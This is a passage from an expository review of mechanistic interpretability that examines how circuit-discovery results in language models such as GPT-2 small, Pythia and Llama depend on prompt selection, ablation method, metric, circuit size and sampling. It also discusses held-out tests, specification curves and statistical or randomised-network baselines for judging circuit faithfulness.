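A good score can mislead even when researchers try to avoid the problem of narrow prompts by searching for the circuit on a wide set from the start. Rai and colleagues show why, using two tasks where each task's circuit did not work on the other task. They mixed the two tasks' prompts half and half and searched for a single circuit.

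In Llama, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, which is worse than an empty circuit would score. The circuit for entity binding scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixed prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, so it matched the addition circuit on addition and beat the entity binding circuit on entity binding.

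The mixed circuit was almost entirely the two specialised circuits put together, not a deeper computation that the tasks share. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. Addition and entity binding are obviously different tasks, but a researcher who mixed two mechanisms under one familiar task name would get the same reassuring score.

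The mixture does not have to be even. When IOI prompts made up 40% of a mixture with sequence completion, the circuit found in GPT-2 small was as faithful on IOI as one found on IOI prompts alone. The result depends somewhat on the search method. It held for all ten combinations of tasks and models with EAP-IG, but for seven of nine with a cruder gradient method. One exception was the mixture of addition and entity binding in Llama, where the circuit did well on addition but scored only 0.08 on entity binding.

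The size of these circuits probably helps. Five per cent of the edges in GPT-2 small is about 1,600 edges, compared with 110 in Nainani and colleagues' version of the original IOI circuit. A large circuit can include two mechanisms more easily, while a strict size limit might force the search to leave out part of one mechanism.

A circuit found on a narrow set of prompts can miss part of the task, while one found on a wide set can obscure how many parts the task has. To address both problems, Rai and colleagues keep all the prompts and group them by which edges matter most for each one. For each prompt, they record the edges that account for 99% of the total importance, then compress this record to 20 numbers before clustering.

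On mixtures of different tasks, the algorithm produced groups that each contained prompts from only one task in all three models, although it had no access to the task labels. For the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in both directions, between 87% and 100% of the prompts landed in groups dominated by a single variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The circuits for these groups separated the variants less reliably than the groups themselves did.

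Unlike narrowing by hand, grouping keeps every prompt, so a researcher who finds a clean circuit for one group still has to say what happened in the others. But Rai and colleagues' automatic rule typically split two or three variants into ten groups. A researcher who didn't know the right number could try several numbers of groups and keep the one that gave the cleanest circuits, which would bring back the original problem. The researcher also has to work out what the prompts in each group have in common, and there may be no simple description.

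### Circuits that differ by template

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* divides tasks further, into individual prompts. The researchers took 1,000 prompts each from IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement, in which the model has to follow a phrase like "The book on the table" with a singular verb. For each prompt, they scored every edge in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, then compared the resulting circuits.

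In all cases, the circuits differed by template. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two clear groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. The researchers infer that a task may have no complete circuit, because people can express it in countless ways and nobody can test them all. They propose defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, though they admit there is no principled way yet to identify those prompts.

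They also hoped that sparse models, like those Gao and colleagues trained, might use one circuit for all templates. As the models became sparser, circuits for different templates did overlap more, but so did circuits for entirely different tasks. The sparser models may therefore have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

This evidence, mostly edge scores and overlaps, does not fully support the pessimistic conclusion. Two circuits that share few edges could still perform the same computation, and running one template's circuit on another template's prompts would test this. The researchers describe one such case, in which they used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, but the model moved towards singular verbs instead. This shows that steering a model this way can backfire, but one case is too few to estimate how often it does.

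Franco and colleagues found something similar by tracing the signals between attention heads in a single run of the model, instead of patching. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, the circuits for individual IOI prompts fell into recurring families according to the prompt's template, including the order of the names. They suggest studying a representative circuit for each family instead of one for the whole task. They also found that the same Name Mover Head can respond to different internal signals in different templates while still copying a name to the output.

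That last result complicates any comparison of circuits by overlap, because two circuits can share a head that responds to different information in each. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family works on another.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran that kind of test and provide the best evidence that circuits can differ while the mechanism stays the same. Their 75 copying circuits came from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompts all share one layout, and the five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control set) differ only in how common the words are in the models' training text.

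The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average index of 0.366, while repeated searches within the same band reached only 0.385. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence of specialised circuits, since almost all of the apparent difference between rare and common words was ordinary variation from one search to the next.

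The circuits also worked on each other's prompts. In each of the five models, a circuit was on average only two or three percentage points less accurate on other bands than on its own. The researchers then took the model's internal state just before its answer on one prompt and inserted it into a run on another. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference between pairs of prompts from the same band and pairs from different bands.

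The paper's finding that edges specific to one band also help on the others is harder to interpret. Adding such edges to the ones common to all five conditions raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the band they came from. But the reported gains equal the entire accuracy gap between the common edges and the full circuit, while elsewhere the paper reports that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. The added edges therefore probably included many that several bands share, which would help on those bands too.

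The averages also obscure how much transfer depended on its direction. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common ones, but circuits found on more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges that the others use. This may well be right, and it is compatible with a single mechanism. But a researcher who had narrowed the task to common words would still have found a circuit that fails on more than a quarter of the prompts with rarer words.

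A finding of no difference is convincing only if the method could have detected one. To check this, the team trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model must copy a word from the prompt, and after another it must ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of these a separate ablation test confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLP blocks.

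The circuit analysis detected the difference in all six. Pairs of circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for pairs for different rules, and the parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This shows that the method can find separate mechanisms when they are very different and researchers have built them in, but not that it would detect two similar mechanisms competing in an ordinary language model.

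The study could also have missed some specialisation in the Pythia models. The transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own band only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The search also kept or removed each edge at all word positions together, so it could have missed cases where bands use the same edge at different positions. The researchers state these limits and claim only that they found no reliable evidence of specialisation.

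They repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits. Those circuits also transferred well, and in only one of the five models were they reliably better on their own frequency band, by about two percentage points. Unlike in the copying task, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and in four of the models, circuits transferred slightly better from common words to rare ones than the reverse. The uneven transfer in the copying task is therefore probably not a general effect of word frequency.

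Bayat Makou and colleagues also show that *source-level* evaluation, a common way of scoring circuits, can make transfer look better than it is. It keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge, so information can flow along connections that are not in the circuit. *Edge-level* evaluation is stricter because it keeps only the edges that the search selected.

To measure the difference, the team scored an incomplete circuit containing only the edges common to all five conditions. In the largest model, it was about 12% accurate at the edge level and about 97% at the source level. Across the five models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 22 to 85 percentage points. A circuit may therefore pass a source-level test on wider prompts because of connections the researcher never claimed were part of it.

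### Overlap and transfer

These studies conflict less once one separates the parts that two circuits share from how well one circuit works on the other's prompts.

| Study | Change to the prompts | Shared structure | Result on the other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Extra mentions of the right name | All heads and edges reused, with 10 or 20 edges added | Faithfulness of 1.285 and 2.586 |
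| Rai and colleagues, pairs that failed both ways | Names to letters, position in a list, added people or text | Jaccard index of 0.30 to 0.48 | Scores 6 to 54 points too low |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Frequency of the words | Average index of 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model | Accuracy 2 to 3 points lower on average |
| *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* | Template | Almost none between some groups of templates | No systematic test |

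The overlap between two circuits is a poor predictor of whether they transfer. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way. Pairs that failed in both directions had a lower index, 0.45, but even two circuits from separate halves of the same variant's prompts reached only 0.58. A low index can therefore come from an unstable search, and, as with the IOI circuit, ten missing edges can matter a great deal when everything else is the same.

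Changing word frequency is also milder than most of the changes Rai and colleagues made. Replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change the prompt's layout or the rule for answering it. Asking about the eighth box instead of the first changes where the answer is, and replacing names with letters changes the kind of token the model has to find and copy.

The two studies' results agree where they cover similar behaviour. Sequence completion is also a form of copying from earlier in the text, and its circuits transferred in all nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs. Copying may be an unusually uniform mechanism. If so, copying tasks are well suited to showing that different circuits can do the same thing, but they give little reason to assume that different circuits usually do.

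Circuits found on different prompts may reflect the same mechanism even if their edges differ. Shared heads also don't establish that a narrow circuit still describes the model on other prompts. For a researcher who has dropped some templates, the most informative check is to run the circuit on them and score it at the edge level, counting a score far above 1 as a failure too. If the circuit does badly, finding a second circuit on the dropped templates can help show whether the model does something different there or the first circuit was merely incomplete.

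### Explaining one component on all text

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) chose one attention head in GPT-2 small and studied what it does across the whole range of text the model was trained on, rather than choosing a behaviour and looking for the components behind it. The head is one of the IOI circuit's two Negative Name Mover Heads, which make the right answer less likely.

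They found that the head mainly suppresses repetition. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely. This usually improves the model's predictions, because repeating an earlier word is often a mistake. In IOI, the right answer is a word from earlier in the prompt, so the head makes that answer less likely.

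To test how much of the head's behavior copy suppression explains, the team removed everything else the head does and measured the effect on ordinary web text. By their measure, copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect. The test used no templates, so the choice of template could not have inflated this figure.

From IOI prompts alone, Wang and colleagues could only guess that the head was hedging, because the task was too narrow to show what the head is for. But McDougall and colleagues needed a whole paper to explain most of what this one head does, out of 144 in a very small model, and their result does not show how the model completes any particular task from beginning to end. They also chose which head to study, and other heads may have no single main job.

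## The other choices that combine with the choice of task

A researcher who has chosen a set of prompts still has to decide what to replace ablated activations with, whether to ablate nodes or edges, which metric to use, how large the circuit may be and how many prompts to sample. Each of these choices can change the circuit or its score, and each can be combined with any set of prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the ablation methods of seven earlier studies, including those on IOI, greater-than and docstrings, and found that no two used the same combination.

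### Replacement values

The IOI circuit's score of 87% comes from replacing the values of the heads outside the circuit with their mean values over three-name prompts. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and the task the same but used the heads' values on individual three-name prompts instead of the means, and the scores were systematically lower.

One likely reason is that a mean mostly removes information, while a value from a single prompt adds wrong information. Suppose a model has to say which of three sports an athlete plays. Using means to remove the athlete's identity leaves accuracy at 33%, the same as guessing. Using values from another prompt can reduce accuracy to 0%, because they push the model towards a particular wrong sport.

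A mean also depends on how many prompts go into it. The IOI team used about seven per template, and the score kept rising as Miller and colleagues averaged over more prompts. The team's choice made their circuit look worse than it could have, which is some evidence that they were not searching for a high score.

Some researchers add random noise to the input instead of swapping a key word for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise made a group of early-to-middle layers stand out two to five times as strongly as word swaps did. On IOI, the two methods picked out different heads with every metric they used. One head that normally helps with the task seemed to hurt it under noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise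 disrupts the model by giving it inputs unlike any it normally handles.

The effect of changing the ablation method is hard to predict. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trained models further so that fewer edges would carry out a behaviour, and ablated with values from counterfactual prompts. With mean values instead, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, but one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

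### Nodes, edges and paths

Ablating a head removes its output everywhere, while ablating an edge only stops one later component from receiving that output. The IOI team described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating heads, so the test left in place many connections between the circuit's 26 heads, even though those connections were not part of the circuit as described.

When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median score was well over 100%. This result is more worrying because the edge version is closer to what the IOI team claimed. Ignoring the token positions that the IOI team had specified for each head gave consistently lower scores. The gap between source-level and edge-level scores in Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits comes from a similar choice.

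Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, is stricter still. It treats every path from input to output separately and swaps in values from other prompts wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap should make no difference. A member of the IOI team later applied it to their circuit and posted the results under the team's companion article. With the MLP blocks left free on every path, as in the original study, the scrubbed model kept 50% of the logit difference. A second version, which allowed only direct interactions between heads in the circuit, kept 22%.

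The standard deviations were 57 and 64 percentage points, so the scrubbed model probably preferred the wrong name on a sizeable minority of prompts. The 87% could still be correct, because it measures how well the 26 heads do with all the connections between them intact, whereas causal scrubbing tests whether the particular connections in the explanation are enough.

### The metric

Researchers may identify different components depending on whether they measure logit difference, probability or KL divergence. Using prompts corrupted by word swaps, Zhang and Nanda detected both Negative Name Mover Heads when they measured logit difference, but only one when they measured the probability of the right answer. If that probability is already close to zero, a head that lowers it further has little visible effect.

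Even with one metric, researchers can average in two ways. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%. The IOI team used the first method. Miller and colleagues found that the second gives substantially higher scores on the same prompts, partly because a few prompts score in the tens of thousands of percent.

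### Size and comparison rules

Methods such as EAP-IG rank the edges, and the researcher decides how many to keep. In their copying experiments, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that moving to the next higher or lower threshold changed the size of a circuit by a factor of two or three, but changed how well circuits transferred by at most 5.5 percentage points. They had chosen the threshold on the mixed control set, so they could not tune it to make the word-frequency bands look alike or different.

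In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) show that a much less visible choice can create a finding. They trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, then compared an ordinary model with one that had 75% of its weights set to zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit. The two lists had a Jaccard overlap of 0.666, which suggests the models share much of their circuitry.

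However, many of the 1,024 heads had equal numbers of connections, and the software broke ties by taking the lowest-numbered head, so it tended to pick the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 expected from a random baseline.

Other results were more robust. Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the size of the circuits they produced. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented attention heads differently, but it changed when they raised the loss allowed for a pruned circuit from 0.04 to 0.08.

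### The sample of prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate that depends on which prompts a researcher samples. They patched edges in GPT-2 small one prompt at a time and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. With EAP, a faster approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

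They then used EAP-IG repeatedly to search for circuits for IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They varied the prompts in three ways and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped. They did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, so the last column averages only the five task and model combinations with results for all three changes.

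| Change to the prompts | Average overlap, all results | Average overlap, same five combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| Generate new prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

Oddly, reshuffling old prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did. The datasets may have differed in other ways, because IOI circuits in Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the first test and 15% in the second. Stability also varied by task. In GPT-2 small, resampling gave the same circuit every time for subject–verb agreement, but the IOI circuits had an average overlap of only 0.67. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

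Changing the search settings had larger effects. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, the researchers took one circuit as a reference. When they ablated with counterfactual values instead of means, the overlap with the reference was 0.571. When they also combined the prompts' scores by taking the median instead of the sum, the overlap fell to 0.086. All three circuits still disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts.

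These circuits were tiny, which exaggerates the differences. The last one had 10 edges and the reference had 28, so their overlap could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36. On IOI, changing the settings lowered the overlap to 0.071, but those circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so nobody would have published them as explanations. The settings also produce only a limited range of circuits. Over 330 searches on greater-than in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared.

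Details that seem unrelated to the task can also affect the circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that runs of ACDC on IOI produced substantially different circuits when only the order of visiting the heads within each layer varied. It also reports that EAP's circuits changed when only the names in the prompts varied.

### Choosing the worse circuit

A researcher who tries several settings will usually keep the circuit with the best score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is a good rule in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They took pairs of equal-sized circuits and scored each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. They then checked on 100 other prompts how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for the greater-than task, a valid year.

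Automated methods have found circuits for IOI, greater-than, docstrings and acronyms. When these circuits were compared in pairs, using ablation with values from other prompts, the circuit with the worse answers got the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. With zero ablation, the range was 37.6% to 44.1%, not much better than chance. Switching from KL divergence to logit difference or probability did not solve the problem.

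How much this matters depends on how much worse the chosen circuit is. When ablation used values from other prompts, the average loss was only one or two percentage points. On 100 test prompts, one point is a single prompt, so some of these reversals may be noise. The results with zeros are less likely to be noise. When Geng and colleagues made their own variants of the published greater-than circuit, ablating with zeros favoured the worse variant in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. With values from other prompts, the rate was 4.4%.

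Geng and colleagues think that ablation distorts the inputs to the components that remain, so a circuit can score well because it is robust to the distortion. To test this, they selected 100 clear reversals and restored some of the full model's own signals to the ablated edges. In 96 of them, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking. They tried up to 50 sets per case, which gave a two-way ranking many chances to flip, but they counted a correction only if it also held on separate prompts. The restored signals may also have supplied information that the circuit could not compute.

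### Counting the analyses

Suppose a researcher is willing to consider three ablations (zeros, means and values from another prompt), three metrics (logit difference, probability and KL divergence), nodes or edges, four size thresholds and five prompt sets. That makes

3 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 360 analyses.

If the researcher commits to one prompt set in advance, 72 analyses remain, the same as the maximum number available to the simulated psychologist in Simmons and colleagues' paper. The 360 results are not independent, because many analyses differ in only one choice. But the results often differ by large and systematic amounts, so using more prompts would not remove the differences.

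KL divergence is ideally 0 and faithfulness is ideally 1, so a specification curve of all 360 scores would need a common scale. Otherwise, each metric would need its own curve of 120 scores. Readers should then look at what share of the scores is close to the ideal.

Suppose a researcher wants to publish a score of 0.95. If scores near 1 occur with most ablations and thresholds, but only for the narrowest prompt set, the clean result depends on narrowing the task. If they occur for all five prompt sets, but only with mean ablation, it depends on the choice of ablation. If only a dozen scores are near 1 and they have no obvious choice in common, the published score probably comes from a lucky combination of choices.

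*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) presents a specification curve for IOI in GPT-2 small, from a preregistered analysis. The curve covers 15,840 combinations of choices, all from published software, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit. Mahale plotted the claim that each circuit would support, rather than a score. Each claim states how many components are involved and whether they lie mainly in early, middle or late layers.

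Two randomly chosen combinations led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, from 41.1% of combinations, was that many components do the task, mostly in early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that a few components do it, mostly in late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their edges.

Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges and was part of the claim. When Mahale left size out of the claim and compared only circuits of the same size, the rate of disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same size. All circuits with 5,000 edges or more supported the same claim. The 27.1% figure is a fairer measure of how often analysts would contradict each other about where the behaviour happens, and it is still high for such a heavily studied task.

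Mahale also calculated how much agreement would improve if everyone made one of the choices the same way. Using the same metric helped most, lowering disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%. Using the same random seed to select the prompts lowered it by only 0.1 points. The sample mattered much less here than in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because a claim about layers is much coarser than a list of edges. The study covers one model and one task, so these figures may not hold elsewhere.

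### Choices that answer different questions

One reply to such counts is that the 360 analyses don't all address the same question. Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, so two ablations can give circuits that explain different things without either being wrong. Replacing activations with their mean over three-name prompts preserves information about the sentence's grammar, so the circuit only has to select the right name. Replacing them with zeros removes that information too, so the circuit also has to determine that the next word should be a name.

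Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position in a text, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that edge's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros breaks the program. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, so their search methods, which use values from other inputs, seemed imperfect. Once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to search for the circuit and to define the correct one, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

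Psychologists have had the same argument about specification curves. *A traveler's guide to the multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) distinguishes options that are equivalent in principle, options that are not, and cases where nobody knows. A result is fragile if equivalent options disagree about it, but options that are not equivalent may disagree only because they measure different things.

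Many choices in circuit research are easy to sort this way. The order of visiting heads, the tie-breaking rule and the names in the prompts should not affect the result, so if they do, that counts against the circuit. Zero ablation and mean ablation are not equivalent for IOI, and a circuit made of edges needs a test that ablates edges. It is less clear whether ablating with means or with values from single prompts is better, or how large a circuit should be. For uncertain choices, Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend running the alternatives as an openly exploratory analysis.

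This reply makes the count of 360 less alarming, but it does not justify choosing an analysis by its result. If the ablation defines the task, a researcher who switches from zero ablation to mean ablation because the score improves has changed the estimand, just as dropping a template would. The reply applies only when researchers state their question and rule out the options that don't fit it. Someone who wants to know which edges GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names could rule out zero ablation and node ablation before seeing any scores, which would leave 2 × 3 × 1 × 4 × 5 = 120 analyses, or 24 for each prompt set.

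## What held-out prompts can and cannot detect

A held-out split is a set of prompts that researchers keep out of the search for a circuit and use only to test it. Machine-learning researchers usually choose these prompts at random from their data. In a circuit study, a random split corrects a score that was too high by luck. It usually can't reveal that narrowing the task has changed the estimand, because the held-out prompts come from the same narrowed set as the prompts used in the search.

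Held-out prompts can reveal narrowing if the researcher sets them aside before narrowing the task. The earlier circuit scores 0.95 on the 40% of the task that the researcher kept and 0.20 on the rest. If the researcher splits the prompts first and drops the 60% only from the half used for discovery, the circuit will score about 0.50 on the other half instead of 0.95. But a lot of narrowing happens before there are any prompts to split, as when a researcher writes a single template and has no others to hold out.

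### How far each split reaches

The table lists five kinds of test, ordered by how far they depart from the prompts used for discovery, and shows which effects of narrowing each can detect.

| Tested on | Inflated score | Changed estimand | Selection across studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fillings of the same templates | Yes | No | No |
| Unseen templates | Yes | Only differences in wording | No |
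| Unseen variants of the task | Yes | Yes, for variants that someone thought of | No |
| Natural text containing the behaviour | Yes | Yes, including how common each kind of prompt is | No |
| An unseen model | Partly | No, if the prompts stay the same | Only the choice of model |

Held-out prompts that put new names into the same templates show how much of a result depended on the particular sample. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found on each. It also introduced CEAP, a refinement of EAP-IG that multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step, rather than averaging the gradients first. CEAP's circuits agreed with one another at least as well as EAP-IG's, and often better. But the researchers ran this comparison separately for each template, because different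 templates still gave different circuits. A better search method or a larger sample can make a circuit more stable without making its template more representative of the task.

To test unseen templates, researchers have to assign whole templates to one side of the split or the other. The number of templates then matters more than the number of prompts. Suppose a circuit's faithfulness varies with a standard deviation of 0.15 between templates and 0.5 between prompts from the same template. With T templates and N prompts in total, the standard error of the average score is roughly

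√(0.15² / T + 0.5² / N)

With 1,000 prompts from 5 templates, the standard error is 0.069. Raising the number of prompts to 100,000 only lowers it to 0.067, but spreading the original 1,000 over 20 templates lowers it to 0.037. A study that reports 100,000 held-out prompts from five templates has tested its circuit on only five sentence patterns with different words filled in.

Unseen templates still share any restriction that their author took for granted. Adding more sentences about shops and gifts would never have exposed the IOI circuit's failure on prompts that repeat the correct name. Finding that failure required someone to think of a new variant of the task. Researchers who dropped prompts while narrowing the task already have the most relevant variants. They should score each one separately because, as Rai and colleagues found, a single circuit can combine several mechanisms and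 still do well on the mixture.

Natural text can contain variants that nobody thought of, and it shows how common each one is. It is harder to use because researchers need counterfactuals and a rule for finding examples of the behaviour, and that rule filters which examples they see. Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes both real school science questions and made-up questions about the colours of objects. For the made-up questions, the team could change the content, such as by swapping a banana for salmon meat, or the format, such as by reordering the answers. They changed only the format of the science questions because those had no common template.

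Testing on another model can show whether a circuit is specific to one model, but it is a weak check for narrowing, because prompts that hide part of a mechanism in one model will probably hide it in another. Head 9 in layer 9 of one model has no counterpart in the next, so researchers have to repeat the search and compare the roles of the components they find. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work that found consistent IOI circuits across Pythia models of different sizes, which is good evidence that the IOI circuit is not peculiar to GPT-2 small. Testing on other models could also expose researchers who tried several models and reported the one with the tidiest circuit.

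None of these tests shows how many behaviours a team looked at and abandoned.

### Circuits that no prompt can tell apart

Some wrong explanations also go undetected whatever prompts are chosen. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A model receives an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the model outputs 1 if either is 1. The output therefore always equals X.

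Suppose a researcher ablates components by setting them to 0. A circuit containing only component A, only component B, or both reproduces the model's output on both possible inputs. All three circuits are perfectly faithful, and there are no other inputs to hold out. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a choice between A and B, which are interchangeable.

Interventions can distinguish these circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1. The circuit containing only B is unaffected and outputs 0, which rules it out. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit containing only A, leaving the circuit with both. The right interventions are obvious in this tiny model but much harder to find in a language model. For example, the backup heads in the IOI circuit only take over once other heads are removed.

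Held-out prompts test whether a circuit matches the model's behaviour on more inputs, but they cannot establish that it is the only circuit that does.

### Comparing a circuit with chance

A faithfulness score is easier to interpret next to the score an arbitrary circuit would get. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024).

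The *equivalence* test checks whether the circuit preserves the behaviour. On each prompt, the researcher compares the circuit's score on the task with the full model's, then counts how often the circuit scores higher. If the two are equivalent, this should happen on about half the prompts. Shi and colleagues allowed a tolerance of 0.1, so a circuit should score higher on between 40% and 60% of prompts.

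*Independence* tests whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit. The researcher ablates the circuit and scores the rest of the model on every prompt. If the circuit contained everything relevant to the task, these scores should be unrelated to the full model's. The researcher measures the dependence between the two lists of scores, then shuffles one list many times to see how much dependence would arise by chance.

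*Minimality* tests whether the circuit contains unnecessary edges. The researcher adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges, and records how much the score changes. Repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times gives a distribution of score changes for presumably useless edges. Removing any edge of the original circuit should change the score more than most of these removals did. The circuit fails if even one of its edges clearly does not meet this standard, after a correction for the number of edges tested.

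Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits from earlier work. Two came from small transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known in advance. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence the way the sequence continued earlier, came from a two-layer model. The percentages are how often each circuit outscored its model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
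|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass by construction | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| Docstrings | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |

The docstring result is unclear because the paper's main text reports a pass, while an appendix reports a fail and adds that fewer than half the edges clearly mattered. The minimality failures were substantial, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

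These tests are strict, and the equivalence test is rather odd because it counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt therefore fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they find no significant problem, which is more likely with little data. The induction dataset has only 40 text sequences, so the induction circuit's pass on independence is weak evidence. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these two tests miss a real problem.

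They also ran an easier test that compares each circuit with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if a behaviour needs 100 particular edges, a random circuit that includes each edge with a probability of 0.9 will contain all of them only about 3 times in 100,000. Still, the result shows that not just any large piece of the model would have done as well.

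On the IOI and greater-than tasks, ablating the whole model with values from other prompts did less damage than ablating only the circuit. This effect disappeared when the ablation used zeros instead. A researcher who argues that a circuit must be important because ablating it hurts performance should therefore also test the effect of ablating larger parts of the model.

All of these tests use the original prompts, so they can't detect a changed estimand. The IOI circuit could have passed them all and still described the model badly when the right name appears twice. Shi and colleagues note that they assume a fixed experimental set-up and that people could p-hack their tests. A researcher can choose the tolerance, the kind of random circuit, and how many random circuits the real one has to beat.

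### Randomised networks

Comparing a circuit with random circuits shows whether the researcher picked a good part of the trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a comparison with randomised networks, to check whether the method would have found something convincing in a model that had learned nothing.

Besides the negative result on film reviews, the paper reports two more positive ones. Classifiers that identified parts of speech from BERT's activations beat those trained on randomised copies, but only in the middle layers. The researchers also tried to predict the location of places from Pythia-160M's activations. The model's input embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through randomised layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. So the trained model adds some information about geography,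 but most of what a classifier finds was already in the input.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing the random network to fit the question. Randomising every weight shows whether training matters, while randomising a single block shows whether that block matters. A partly trained copy of the model can show whether a structure appears before the behaviour does. Some of these checks require at most one extra run of the model.

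The paper applied its test only to classifiers, and circuits raise an extra difficulty. A fully randomised GPT-2 small gives "Mary" and "John" almost equal probability, so the denominator of the faithfulness formula is close to zero and the scores become erratic. Researchers could use KL divergence instead, or randomise only some of the layers so that the model can still do part of the task. They also have to repeat any narrowing on the random networks.

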